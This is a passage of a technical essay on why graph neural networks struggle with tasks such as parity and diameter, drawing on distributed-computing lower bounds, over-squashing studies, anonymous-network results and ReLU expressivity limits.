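No algorithm can two-colour every path of 34 nodes in 10 rounds. In a path with nodes numbered 1 to 34 in order, nodes 1 and 23 are 22 steps apart, so they must get the same colour. If node 12 is moved to the end of the path, after node 34, then nodes 1 and 23 are 21 steps apart and must get different colours. But node 12 was 11 steps from both of them, and its new place is 12 steps from node 23, so nothing within 10 steps of either node has changed. Each node therefore gets the same colour as before, and the algorithm colours one of the two paths wrongly.

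The same argument rules out $T$ rounds on any path with at least $3T + 4$ nodes, so the number of rounds must be at least about a third of the path's length. The same is true of rings with an even number of nodes. The University of Freiburg's lecture slides *Lower bounds* list two-colouring as a task that takes a number of rounds proportional to $n$.

If one end of the path is marked, two-colouring becomes a propagation task, because each node can take the opposite colour to its neighbour nearer the mark. The rule is trivial, but the colouring still takes $n - 1$ rounds to reach the far end.

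### When messages have a limited size

The CONGEST model matches GNNs more closely than LOCAL does because it limits each message to $s$ bits, usually about the number needed to write a node's identifier. *What Graph Neural Networks Cannot Learn* (Loukas, 2019) uses CONGEST to turn known limits on distributed algorithms into limits on GNNs.

Suppose a GNN runs for $d$ rounds (its depth) and each node's state holds $w$ numbers (its width) of $p$ bits each. If the sender transmits its state and name, which takes $wp + \log_2 n$ bits, the receiver can combine them with information it already has to compute the message. A CONGEST algorithm can therefore simulate the GNN in $d$ rounds with messages of that size. If no such algorithm can solve a problem, the GNN can't either.

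Many lower bounds in CONGEST come from a two-person puzzle. Alice and Bob each have a string of $q$ bits and want to find out whether any position holds a 1 in both strings. Without randomness, they have to exchange at least $q$ bits. To apply this to a graph problem, researchers build a graph in which Alice and Bob each control half, and solving the problem also solves the puzzle.

In a graph that works for the diameter, Alice has nodes $a_1, \dots, a_k$, nodes $a'_1, \dots, a'_k$, and a hub, and Bob has nodes $b_1, \dots, b_k$, nodes $b'_1, \dots, b'_k$, and a hub.

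- All nodes within each of the four groups are neighbours.
- Each hub is joined to every node in its own half and to the other hub.
- Each $a_i$ is joined to $b_i$, and each $a'_i$ to $b'_i$.
- The strings have $k^2$ bits, one for each pair $(i, j)$. Alice joins $a_i$ to $a'_j$ if her bit for that pair is 0, and Bob joins $b_i$ to $b'_j$ if his is 0.

A two-step route from $a_i$ to $b'_j$ can only pass through $a'_j$, which requires Alice's edge, or through $b_i$, which requires Bob's. If both bits are 1, neither edge exists and the shortest route takes three steps, through the two hubs. The same condition determines the distance from $a'_j$ to $b_i$, and all other pairs of nodes are always within two steps. The diameter is therefore 3 if both strings have a 1 at the same position, and 2 otherwise.

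Alice and Bob could now run any CONGEST algorithm for the diameter together. Each would simulate the nodes in one half, and they would exchange only the messages that cross between the halves. With $2k + 1$ crossing edges and messages in both directions, at most $2s(2k+1)$ bits cross in each round. Since $k^2$ bits have to cross in total, the number of rounds is at least

$$\frac{k^2}{2s(2k+1)}$$

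which grows in proportion to $n/s$. For $k = 10{,}000$, the graph has 40,002 nodes and a name takes 16 bits. With 16-bit messages, the algorithm needs at least 157 rounds, although no two nodes are more than three steps apart.

### Depth times width

Loukas derives bounds of this kind for a range of problems. They hold up to a constant factor.

| Problem | Condition on depth $d$ and width $w$ |
|---|---|
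| Computing the diameter | $dw \ge n/\log n$ |
| Estimating the diameter to within a factor of 3/2 | $dw \ge \sqrt{n}/\log n$ |
| Detecting a cycle of a given odd length, 5 or more | $dw \ge n/\log n$ |
| Detecting a cycle of a given even length, 4 or more | $dw \ge \sqrt{n}/\log n$ |
| Shortest path, spanning tree or minimum cut, to within any constant factor | $d\sqrt{w} \ge \sqrt{n}/\log n$ |
| Largest independent set, with constant width | $d \ge n^2/\log^2 n$ |

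These bounds apply even if nodes have unique names and each layer can compute any function, so they also apply to weaker networks. But they are worst-case bounds, which means that for each problem some graph requires this much, while typical graphs may require far less. They also don't cover networks with a readout, because a powerful enough readout could reconstruct the whole graph after one round and solve the problem itself.

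The condition for shortest paths is consistent with the good fit between GNNs and Bellman–Ford. Even in a graph with a small diameter, the path with the smallest total length can have many edges, and Bellman–Ford needs one round per edge.

The bounds are often weak at ordinary sizes. In the graph with 40,002 nodes, a state of 64 16-bit numbers reduces the minimum from 157 rounds to 3, and distance alone can require at least that many.

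Loukas also tested whether GNNs could detect cycles of length 4 in graphs with 8 to 44 nodes. The 240 trained networks had between 5 and 20 rounds and between 2 and 20 numbers per state. The best networks classified every test graph correctly at up to 16 nodes, but none exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on larger graphs, and none reached 80 per cent on the largest. Accuracy generally rose with $dw$, consistent with the theory. However, $\sqrt{n}/\log_2 n$ is only about 1.2 for 44 nodes, while even the smallest network had $dw = 10$, so the bound does not explain these failures. Difficulties in training probably account for much of them. Loukas offers the experiment only as a qualitative check.

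*Rethinking GNN Expressive Power from a Distributed Computational Model Perspective* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach by changing the CONGEST model in two ways. CONGEST puts no limit on the computation at each node, so the modified model adds one. CONGEST also does not cover networks that compute extra features before message passing begins, so the modified model treats this preprocessing as a separate phase and counts the computation it uses.

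Preprocessing can solve the task unnoticed. Some networks receive the resistance between every pair of nodes, calculated as if each edge were a one-ohm resistor. The resistance between an edge's two ends is exactly 1 if the edge is their only connection, and lower otherwise. A threshold is then enough to find the edges whose removal would disconnect the graph. Cui and colleagues trained a model with one adjustable threshold and no access to the graph, and it identified these edges perfectly in every test graph. Computing all the resistances takes longer than solving the original problem with a textbook algorithm.

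Their second correction concerns colour refinement, a procedure that repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and its neighbours' labels. Theorists often treat one step of it as one round of message passing. Cui and colleagues prove that, when states are narrow, a step can require a depth proportional to

$$D + \frac{m}{w \log n}$$

where $D$ is the diameter and $m$ here is the number of edges. A node receives its neighbours' labels in one round, but the new labels have to be short and consistent across the whole graph, which requires comparisons between distant nodes. The usual one-round account avoids this cost by letting labels become very long.

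### Over-squashing

In a tree where every node has two children, the root has $2^r$ nodes at distance $r$. *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (Alon and Yahav, 2020) argues that GNNs fail at long distances because information from exponentially many nodes has to fit into a fixed-size state. The paper calls this over-squashing.

To test the idea, they gave every leaf of such a tree a letter and a distinct number, and gave the root one of these numbers. The network had to output the letter of the leaf with the matching number. All edges pointed towards the root, so information about which letter was needed could not reach the leaves, and the messages arriving at the root had to preserve every leaf's letter. The networks had one more round of message passing than the depth of the tree, so distance was not the obstacle.

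A graph convolutional network (GCN), which takes a weighted average of neighbours' states, fitted the training data perfectly at depth 3 but reached only 70 per cent training accuracy at depth 4. Two designs that can filter incoming messages still fitted the data perfectly at depth 4. At depth 5, with 32 leaves, none of the networks did.

Alon and Yahav also calculated how much a state has to hold. After allowing for the fact that the order of siblings does not matter, a tree of depth $r$ has

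$$\frac{(2^r)!}{2^{\,2^r - 1}}$$

possible arrangements of letters. Telling them apart takes 30 bits at depth 4, 87 bits at depth 5 and 1,429 bits at depth 8. A state of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 1,024 bits, so no such network can succeed at depth 8. At depths 4 and 5, however, there was plenty of room. Those failures concern what training found, as Alon and Yahav partly acknowledge when they note that gradient descent may not find a way to store the information even if one exists.

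Later work often defines over-squashing by sensitivity instead. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) measures how much a node's final state changes when a distant node's input changes slightly, and calls it over-squashing when this effect shrinks rapidly with distance. This problem differs from lack of space because a signal can fade even when it is the only one on its path.

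Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025) separate distance from bandwidth with two tasks in *Short-Range Oversquashing*. In the first, a network copies a label from one node of a ring to another $r$ steps away. They prove that this takes at least $r$ rounds but that the width need not grow with $r$, because each node only has to pass the label on. Trained GCNs still get worse as $r$ increases, and the gradients used to adjust their weights shrink. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) also reports that standard networks gradually fail on this task as the distance grows.

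The second task connects $n$ senders and $n$ receivers to one central node. Each receiver needs the label of a particular sender, so all the labels have to pass through the centre. Two rounds are enough, but if each number has $b$ bits, the central node's states must together contain at least

$$\frac{n}{2b}\log_2\frac{n}{2}$$

numbers. Adding more central nodes does not help, because they all receive the same messages and end up in the same state. GCNs did worse as $n$ grew, while their gradients shrank only slightly. A transformer, in which any two nodes can interact directly, got every answer right.

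Here, too, the task is harder in practice than the formula implies. For $n = 200$, the formula requires only 21 numbers of 32 bits each, far fewer than the 256 or 1,024 the networks had. Mishayev and colleagues suspect that the main problem is encoding a large collection of labels without distorting it.

Researchers disagree about how much over-squashing matters outside such constructed tasks. Alon and Yahav reduced errors on a set of small molecules by 42 per cent on average by connecting all nodes to each other in the last layer. Most of the networks already had enough rounds to carry information across the molecules, so the gain did not come from greater reach. But *Position: Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing* (2026) reports no consistent improvement in accuracy from measures against over-squashing.

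### Measuring how far trained networks reach

Part of the disagreement arises because some "long-range" benchmarks hardly need distant information. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, define a network's range at node $u$ as the average distance of the inputs that affect its output $F_u$, weighted by the strength of their effect:

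$$\hat\rho_u = \frac{\sum_v \left|\partial F_u / \partial x_v\right| \, d(u,v)}{\sum_v \left|\partial F_u / \partial x_v\right|}$$

If a neighbour has an effect of 3 and a node five steps away has an effect of 1, the range is $(3 \times 1 + 1 \times 5)/4 = 2$.

They applied this measure to the Long Range Graph Benchmark, for years the standard test. On its image task, message-passing networks had a range of 2 to 3 steps, while transformers had a range of about 10 and were more accurate. On its two peptide tasks, message-passing networks had a range of about 1 and did better than the transformers, which suggests that these tasks are mostly local.

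*Can You Hear Me Now?* (Miglior, Tolloso and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more demanding benchmark, ECHO. Its synthetic part has 10,080 graphs, including trees, grids and ladders, with diameters from 17 to 40. Networks must predict each node's distance from a marked source, each node's eccentricity (its distance from the farthest node), or the diameter of the graph. The table gives average errors in steps.

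| Network | Distance from source | Eccentricity | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.10 | 5.23 | 3.83 |
| GIN, with a sum aggregator | 2.23 | 4.87 | 1.63 |
| A-DGN, designed to keep signals from fading | 1.18 | 4.98 | 1.15 |
| DRew, which also sends messages over several steps | 1.28 | 4.65 | 1.24 |
| GRIT, a transformer for graphs | 0.12 | 5.09 | 1.01 |

Direct connections between distant nodes help a lot with computing distances from a source, but hardly at all with eccentricity. All ten networks in the study had eccentricity errors between 4.65 and 5.47, so long distances can't be the only difficulty. The diameter results look better, but a readout that counts nodes may already give a fair estimate within each type of graph. The test graphs also have the same range of diameters as the training graphs, so ECHO does not test generalisation to longer distances.

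Bianchi tested this on a path graph, where a network had to copy one of five labels from one marked node to another and ignore three distractors. The training distances were 2 to 10 steps, and the local networks could pass information up to 20 steps. Four of them, each at least 99.6 per cent accurate at every training distance, fell to about 20 per cent at 15 steps, which is no better than guessing. A fifth, Stable-ChebNet, scored 95 per cent at 20 steps and 20 per cent at 21, just beyond its reach. Two transformers stayed at 100 per cent up to 40 steps. The local networks succeeded again when Bianchi moved the two marked nodes closer together in the same large graphs, so the size of the graph did not cause the failures.

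Repeated averaging is slow over long distances because it spreads influence like a random walk, which moves back and forth and ends up only about $\sqrt{T}$ steps away after $T$ rounds. Doubling the effective range therefore takes about four times as many rounds, from roughly 100 for 10 steps to 400 for 20.

Taking a maximum does not dilute a signal in this way. Training can also produce networks that carry a simple signal very far, as Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found with their mazes.

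### Why bandwidth does not block a global residue

The sum of all labels mod $m$ is fully subject to the distance limit, because a distant node influences the answer as strongly as a near one. Bamberger and colleagues' measure of range can be applied to parity by flipping bits instead of making small changes to the inputs. By that measure, a network that output the parity of all the labels at one end of a 41-node path would have a range of 20, far more than the 2 to 3 steps of the message-passing networks on the image task.

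Bandwidth is a much smaller problem than distance. If Alice and Bob each have half of the nodes, Alice can send Bob the sum of her labels mod $m$, which is one number between 0 and $m - 1$, or a single bit for parity, however many nodes she has. A bandwidth argument like the one for the diameter therefore can't produce a bound that grows with the graph.

Summing from the leaves of a rooted tree up to its root, as in the earlier example with $m = 4$, achieves this. The number of rounds depends on the tree's height, but message size depends only on $m$. Even the full count of marked nodes would fit in about $\log_2 n$ bits, the usual size of a CONGEST message.

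The same holds in Alon and Yahav's tree, where the number of nodes feeding into the root grows exponentially with depth. At depth 8, finding the right letter requires the states below the root to preserve 1,429 bits about 256 leaves. Computing the parity of 256 bits at the leaves requires far less, because each node can add its children's bits mod 2 and pass on only the resulting bit.

Computing parity also takes far fewer rounds than computing the diameter in the graph of 40,002 nodes. Suppose Alice's hub is the marked root and every node already has a parent on a shortest route to it. Two rounds of one-bit messages bring the parity of the number of marked nodes to the hub, and two more send it back to every node. Computing the diameter takes at least 157 rounds, even with 16-bit messages.

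## Double counting and symmetry: why flooding works for a minimum and not for a sum

One-bit messages are enough for parity if the graph has a marked root and every other node has a parent. Most input graphs have neither, so a label can reach the same node by several routes, and the node counts it more than once. Nodes with identical surroundings always behave identically, so no rule can make only one of them pass the label on.

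### Why repeated messages spoil a sum

An operation is idempotent if combining a value with itself gives back that value. Minimum, maximum and logical OR are idempotent. For example, the minimum of 3 and 3 is 3. Nodes can therefore flood such values through the graph, sending them along every edge in every round, because repeated copies don't change the result.

*Distributed anonymous discrete function computation and averaging* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis, 2010) uses a task of this kind as its introductory example. Each node starts with a 0 or a 1, and every node has to find out whether there is a 1 anywhere. The nodes follow the rule for breadth-first search, with every 1 as a source. In a connected graph with $n$ nodes, every node has the right answer within $n$ steps. However, a node that still holds 0 can't tell whether this is final, because there may be a 1 farther away than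 any message has yet travelled.

Addition is not idempotent. A second copy of a 3 turns it into 6, and mod 2 a second copy of a 1 erases the first. If every node repeatedly adds its neighbours' values to its own, node $v$ holds

$$h_v^{(t)} = \sum_u W_t(u,v)\, x_u$$

after $t$ rounds, where $W_t(u,v)$ is the number of walks from $u$ to $v$ in $t$ moves, and each move either follows an edge or stays put. The sum counts walks instead of nodes. This is why the five-node path with labels 2, 0, 1, 0 and 3 gave a readout of 34 after two rounds, although the labels add up to 6. The middle label entered the total nine times and the two end labels five times each.

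### A ring on which the parity never appears

Taking remainders in every round does not solve the problem. Suppose four nodes P, Q, R and S form a ring in that order, with P holding a 1 and the others holding 0. In each round, every node adds its two neighbours' bits to its own, mod 2.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

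The parity is 1, so all four nodes should end with a 1. Instead, the bits return to their starting values after two rounds and alternate between these two patterns forever.

A matrix calculation gives the same result for every choice of starting bits. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere, and let $I$ be the identity matrix, which leaves the bits unchanged. One round multiplies the list of bits by $A + I$, and two rounds multiply it by

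$$(A+I)^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&1\\ 1&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&1\\ 1&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3&2&2&2\\ 2&3&2&2\\ 2&2&3&2\\ 2&2&2&3 \end{pmatrix} \equiv I \pmod 2$$

For the parity to appear at every node, every entry would have to be odd.

The entries for P and R are even because each walk from P to R has a mirror image that swaps Q and S. P's bit therefore reaches R an even number of times and cancels. It would still cancel if nodes also remembered earlier bits and added them in, because every copy of P's bit would still have a mirror image.

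The rule works on some graphs, so testing it only on triangles would make it look correct. In a triangle, every node has the parity after one round and keeps it. In a complete graph with four nodes, every node also has the parity after one round, but in the second round it adds four equal bits and gets 0.

Ordinary sums without remainders lose less information. After two rounds, R holds 2, and halving this would recover P's bit. But the right correction depends on the number of walks, so it varies across graphs and nodes.

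### Colour refinement

Q and S have the same starting bit and the same neighbours, so any rule that makes Q pass P's bit on to R makes S pass it on too. Double counting therefore can't be avoided by letting only Q send the bit.

Colour refinement, also called the 1-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test or 1-WL, determines which nodes are in this position. Every node starts with its label as its colour. In each round it gets a new colour,

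$$c^{(t)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c^{(t-1)}(v),\ \{\!\!\{c^{(t-1)}(u) : u \in N(v)\}\!\!\}\Big)$$

where HASH gives different colours to different inputs. Two nodes keep the same colour only if they had the same colour before and their neighbours' colours match, including repeats. Jegelka reports that no GNN of the standard kind can separate graphs that this procedure leaves alike, and that a GNN whose functions never merge different inputs separates just as much as the procedure does.

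Take two unlabelled rings, one with five nodes and one with six, and start every node with the same colour. Each node in either ring has two neighbours of its own colour, so every update gives them all the same new colour. After any number of rounds, every node in both rings therefore has the same state, whatever the weights and the aggregator. Without a readout, no node can compute whether its ring has an odd number of nodes. If all nodes carry a mark, answering this means computing the parity of the number of marked nodes.

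Labels do not help if their pattern repeats. A triangle with one marked node and a ring of six with marks on two opposite nodes are also indistinguishable. In both, a marked node has two unmarked neighbours, and an unmarked node has one neighbour of each kind. The number of marked nodes is odd in the triangle and even in the ring.

### What identical nodes can compute

A network is anonymous if its nodes have no names and all run the same algorithm. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that no deterministic algorithm can choose a leader in certain symmetric anonymous networks. Di Luna and Viglietta note in *Optimal Computation in Anonymous Dynamic Networks* (2022) that her results also imply that nodes without a leader cannot count themselves.

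Hendrickx and colleagues prove a general limit that holds even for nodes more capable than those of a standard GNN. Their nodes can tell their neighbours apart and send each one a different message, but are not given the size of the network. The proof compares a ring of starting values with a longer ring that repeats the same sequence several times. Each node in the short ring goes through the same states as its copies in the long one, so both rings must produce the same answer. So even with unlimited memory, the nodes can only compute functions that depend solely on the proportions of the different starting values.

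| Computable | Not computable |
|---|---|
| Whether any node is marked | Whether exactly one node is marked |
| Whether at least half of the nodes are marked | Whether marked nodes outnumber unmarked ones by at least ten |
| The proportion of marked nodes, with unlimited memory | The number of marked nodes mod $m$, for any $m > 1$ |

A majority vote is therefore possible, although it also depends on every node. Replacing the network with two copies of itself doesn't change the majority, but it can change the parity.

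Nodes can work out proportions by counting edges between groups. *Computing in Anonymous Dynamic Networks with One-Bit Communications* (2026) does this with one-bit messages. Nodes in some groups send 1 and the rest send 0, then each node counts the neighbours that sent the opposite bit. In the triangle with one mark, the marked node counts two such neighbours and each unmarked node counts one. Both groups are counting the same edges, so $2c_1 = c_0$, where $c_1$ is the number of marked nodes and $c_0$ the number of unmarked ones, and one third of the nodes are marked. The ring of six gives the same equation and therefore the same proportion.

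*Computing on an Anonymous Ring* (Attiya, Snir and Warmuth, 1988) requires every node to halt with its final answer, which is much harder. It proves that, under this requirement, no single algorithm that works on rings of every size can compute a function with more than one possible answer. Suppose an algorithm takes at most $T$ rounds on one ring where the answer is 0 and on another where it is 1. A much longer ring can contain many copies of the first followed by many copies of the second. Nodes deep inside the first stretch then halt with 0 and nodes deep inside the second halt with 1, so they disagree about the same ring. This rules out even the search for a single marked node, which flooding solves if nodes never have to announce that they have finished.

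If the algorithm may depend on the ring's size $n$, parity becomes computable. Each node sends its bit in both directions and forwards the bits it receives until they have travelled halfway round, so every node can reconstruct the whole ring. According to Attiya and colleagues, this method can compute any function whose value stays the same when the ring is rotated or reflected. When all nodes work in step, parity takes a number of messages proportional to $n \log n$, while a logical AND takes a number proportional to $n$. With a leader, parity also takes a number proportional to $n$.

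### Agents that meet in pairs

In population protocols, anonymous agents with very little memory can compute residues, but they interact under different rules. *Computation in networks of passively mobile finite-state sensors* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2006) introduced the model for small mobile devices that interact when they meet. Only two agents interact at a time, and each has a fixed number of possible states.

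For parity, every agent starts as active and holds its own bit. When two active agents meet, one keeps the sum of their bits mod 2 and the other becomes passive. A passive agent copies the answer of any active agent it meets. With starting bits 1, 1, 0 and 1, a run might go as follows, where a dash means passive:

| Meeting | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P and Q | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
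| R and S | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| P and R | 1 | – | – | – |

P now holds the parity of all four bits, and the others copy it when they next meet P.

Unlike message passing, a meeting changes both agents in one joint step. P takes over Q's bit as Q gives it up, so the sum of the active bits mod 2 never changes. The step can also put two agents that were in the same state into different states, as it did with P and Q. *Playing With Population Protocols* (2009) explicitly allows such asymmetric rules in its definition. In a GNN, all nodes update at once by the same rule, so two neighbours of the same colour would either both keep their bits or both give them up.

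The protocol gradually chooses a leader, the last active agent. The agents don't need to know how many there are, but the protocol needs a fairness condition on their meetings, since the last two active agents might otherwise never meet. As in flooding, no agent can tell when the answer is final.

*The computational power of population protocols* shows that if any two such agents may meet, they can answer exactly those yes-or-no questions expressible with addition and comparison of counts. These include all questions about residues and majorities, but not whether one count is the square of another.

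Small changes in such models can greatly change what they can compute. *Decision Power of Weak Asynchronous Models of Distributed Computing* (Czerner, Guttenberg and colleagues, 2021) compares seven classes of networks of identical finite-state nodes. Only one class can decide a majority vote on every network, although three can if the number of neighbours has a fixed limit. Neural networks can also work without simultaneous rounds. In *Asynchronous Neural Networks for Learning in Graphs* (2022), nodes react to each message separately, and differences in message delays supply the asymmetry that the graph lacks, which makes it possible to distinguish any two graphs with different structures.

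### A marked root, or the size of the graph

Nodes can convert proportions into counts if they are given the size of any one group. For example, if exactly one node is marked and marked nodes make up one sixth of the graph, the graph has six nodes. Di Luna and Viglietta prove that anonymous nodes can compute every function of the label counts, including every residue, if there is at least one leader and the nodes are given the number of leaders. This holds even if the edges change from round to round. If the network is connected in every round, all nodes have the right answer after at most $2n - 2$ rounds.

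A marked root also lets nodes form a tree and send each label upwards only once, which avoids double counting. In the shortest-path experiments of Wittig and colleagues, marking the source made the difference between success and failure. But someone has to supply the mark, and the parity of a graph's labels has no natural root, unlike a shortest-path problem, where the source is part of the question.

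In a connected graph, knowing the number of nodes serves the same purpose as having a root. If a third of the nodes are marked, a graph with six nodes has two marked nodes and parity 0, while a graph with three nodes has one marked node and parity 1. Rosenbluth and Grohe (2025) prove in *Repetition Makes Perfect* that a recurrent GNN with a sum aggregator can compute anything that colour refinement does not rule out, provided each node's starting state includes the graph's size. A single setting of the weights works for graphs of every size. Every node in a connected graph can therefore compute the parity of the number of marked nodes.

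The construction makes the network simulate a general-purpose computer. Rosenbluth and Grohe give an upper bound on the worst-case overhead proportional to $n^{10}k^2$, where $n$ is the number of nodes and $k$ is the length of the longest label in bits. For 100 nodes with one-bit labels, this is $10^{20}$ before any constant factor. The construction shows only that the task is expressible, and Rosenbluth and Grohe leave open whether one with less overhead exists.

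### Node names

Giving each node a unique name removes both obstacles. Each node can send its label together with its name, and every node keeps a set of all the pairs it has received. Adding a pair that is already in the set changes nothing, so the operation is idempotent and flooding works again. Di Luna and Viglietta point out that after $n$ rounds every node in a connected network has the complete set and can compute any function of the labels. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists node identifiers as one way to overcome the limits of colour refinement.

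Flooding the full set of names and labels requires large messages. With 1,000 nodes, 10-bit names and one-bit labels, the set takes 11,000 bits. Nodes can send much less by flooding only the largest name, making its owner the root of a tree, and adding up the labels along that tree. But this takes several coordinated stages, and a network trained on final answers would have to learn all of them.

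Names also carry information that the answer should not depend on. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose answer stays the same however distinct names are assigned to the nodes. These networks classify individual nodes, using a fixed number of rounds and no readout.

With a maximum aggregator, names help only a little with counting. A node can check whether it has at least two neighbours by comparing the largest and smallest names it receives. Without names this is impossible, because the maximum of several equal messages is the same as the maximum of one. But even with names and arbitrarily complicated update functions, a maximum GNN cannot decide whether a node has an even number of neighbours. The property that makes a maximum suitable for flooding also prevents it from counting in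 a single step. The theorem leaves open whether a recurrent network could count a node's neighbours by going through them one at a time.

A sum aggregator can count neighbours without names, but names do surprisingly little to help it tell distant nodes apart. Ordinary neural networks are continuous, so a small enough change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Suppose a network gives a positive output at some node of the triangle with one mark when the names are 5, 7 and 9. If the ring of six, which has two marks, had the names 5, 7, 9, 5, 7 and 9, the corresponding nodes would give the same output. Changing the last three names to 5.001, 7.001 and 9.001 makes all six different, and if the change is small enough, the output stays positive. Since the answer must not depend on the choice of names, the output at this node of the ring is positive for all names, and the network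 treats a ring with two marks like a triangle with one.

Soeteman and colleagues prove this for all pairs of graphs in which one covers the other as the ring of six covers the triangle. A network can partly escape the argument by outputting exactly 0 for one of the two answers. However, if it has to keep a fixed gap between "yes" and "no", as a reliable classifier should, replacing every name with 0 would leave its answers unchanged.

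The problem disappears if any two names differ by at least some fixed amount, as whole numbers do. A continuous sum network can then express every fixed-radius task with a clear gap between the two answers.

There is also no general way to verify that a trained network ignores the particular names it receives. Soeteman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this for every maximum GNN whose update functions are piecewise linear and may have jumps. The same kind of argument applies to sum networks with ordinary ReLU layers, which replace negative numbers with 0.

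### Random names

If the input does not name the nodes, each node can draw a random number and use it as a name. Rosenbluth and Grohe prove that this removes the limits of colour refinement on connected graphs. A recurrent GNN given random starting values and the graph's size can then compute every computable function that does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. The total number of random bits needed is proportional to $n \log n$.

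The network returns the correct answer with probability above one half and otherwise returns a blank. After ten independent runs, the probability of only blanks is below one in a thousand.

Two nodes may draw the same number, and this becomes more likely as the graph grows. With 20-bit numbers, of which there are about a million, the probability that at least two nodes share a number is about 0.5 per cent among 100 nodes and about 38 per cent among 1,000. Di Luna and Viglietta note that random names therefore require an estimate of the network's size, and they consider only deterministic algorithms. If a GNN is trained on small graphs, where the numbers are almost always distinct, duplicates may appear when it is run on larger ones.

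*Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber, 2026) proves a similar result for a class of GNNs that includes many common designs and has a built-in sum over all nodes. With random features, these networks can approximate practically any function that does not depend on the order of the nodes, with probability as close to 1 as desired. But the theorem covers only graphs of one fixed size, so it does not guarantee that a single network works on larger graphs.

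Gonon and colleagues also cite evidence that networks generalise worse with random features, probably because the networks fit the particular random numbers in the training data. One possible remedy is to run the network several times with fresh random numbers and average the outputs, though each extra run takes more computation. Gonon and colleagues prove that averaging pushes the network towards answers that do not depend on the numbering of the nodes, and that the network can still approximate any function with this property.

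### A readout

A sum readout avoids double counting because it adds each node's state exactly once. In the unlabelled rings, where every node has the same state $h$, it returns $5h$ for five nodes and $6h$ for six. A mean or maximum readout returns $h$ for both, so it cannot tell them apart. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) shows more generally that averaging can discard structure that the node states still contain, so the readout itself can be a bottleneck.

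Rosenbluth and Grohe also prove that a recurrent GNN with a global sum in every round no longer needs the graph's size as an input, because it can compute the size by adding up a 1 from every node. The graph does not have to be connected either, but the computation is no longer local.

A readout does not recover structural information that the node states lack. Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, compare two separate triangles with a ring of six. Both graphs have six nodes with two neighbours each, so even a sum readout gives the same result for both. The first graph has two cycles and the second has one, so a GNN without extra information cannot compute the parity of the number of cycles.

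Whether numbering each node's neighbours helps depends on the numbering. Garg and colleagues give one numbering that lets a network separate these two graphs and another that does not. They also prove that, for some numberings, such networks cannot determine a graph's diameter or the length of its shortest cycle.

The number of marked nodes does not depend on the edges, so none of these structural limits affect it. A sum readout computes it exactly without any message passing, and the network then only has to take the remainder.

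## Remainders of large counts: why a readout is not enough

Ordinary code takes a remainder with one instruction, but a standard neural network has no such operation. The network after the readout usually consists of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0. Suppose the readout gives the exact count $c$ of marked nodes, and this network must output the parity of $c$.

### Straight pieces and a target that keeps changing

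With one hidden layer of $d$ units, the output is

$$f(c) = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i c + b_i)$$

Each unit adds at most one bend, so $f$ consists of at most $d + 1$ straight pieces.

For parity, $f$ has to rise between 0 and 1, fall between 1 and 2, rise again between 2 and 3, and so on. Each of these intervals needs a piece that slopes the right way, and two adjacent intervals can't share one because they need opposite slopes. Counts from 0 to 1,000 give 1,000 intervals, so the network needs at least 1,000 pieces, 999 bends and therefore 999 units. Treating every output above ½ as "odd" and every output below ½ as "even" doesn't reduce this number, because the output still has to rise and fall just as often. With 1,000 units, an exact solution is

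$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-2) - \dots - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-999)$$

Extra layers can produce many more linear pieces per unit, but any fixed ReLU network still has finitely many. After the last bend, the output is a single straight line. That line is either constant or crosses ½ at most once, so beyond some count the network always gives the same answer and is wrong half the time.

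Thresholds are much easier to compute than remainders. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c-3)$ is 0 when the count $c$ is at most 2 and 1 when it is 3 or more, so two units are enough to determine whether a graph of any size has at least three marked nodes.

The problem remains when message passing precedes the readout. In a ring of $k$ marked nodes, all nodes share the same state $h$, which does not depend on $k$, so a sum readout returns $kh$. The final network, which has finitely many pieces, again has to compute parity from a number that grows with $k$.

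### Even degree

The same difficulty arises inside a GNN when a node has to determine whether its degree is even. A sum aggregator gives it the degree in one round, but further rounds can produce nonlinear functions of the degree. For example, in a star with $k$ leaves, the centre can count the leaves and send $k$ to each of them. If each leaf returns $k$, the centre's next sum is $k^2$.

Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe (2023), in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum*, prove that the centre's output is piecewise polynomial in $k$ for any GNN that uses a finite combination of sum, mean and maximum aggregators with ReLU networks. The design of the network limits the number of pieces and their degree, whatever the weights. So no such GNN can approximate a function of $k$ that does not approach a polynomial as $k$ grows.

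*The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that no single GNN can decide, on graphs of every size, whether a node has even degree. A nonconstant polynomial of degree $r$ crosses ½ at most $r$ times, so it cannot keep alternating between 0 and 1. The result applies to GNNs with a fixed number of rounds whose activations are piecewise linear, like ReLU, or can be approximated by piecewise linear functions.

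### Folding the number line

For a limited range of counts, depth makes parity cheap. The expression

$$c - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c - 512)$$

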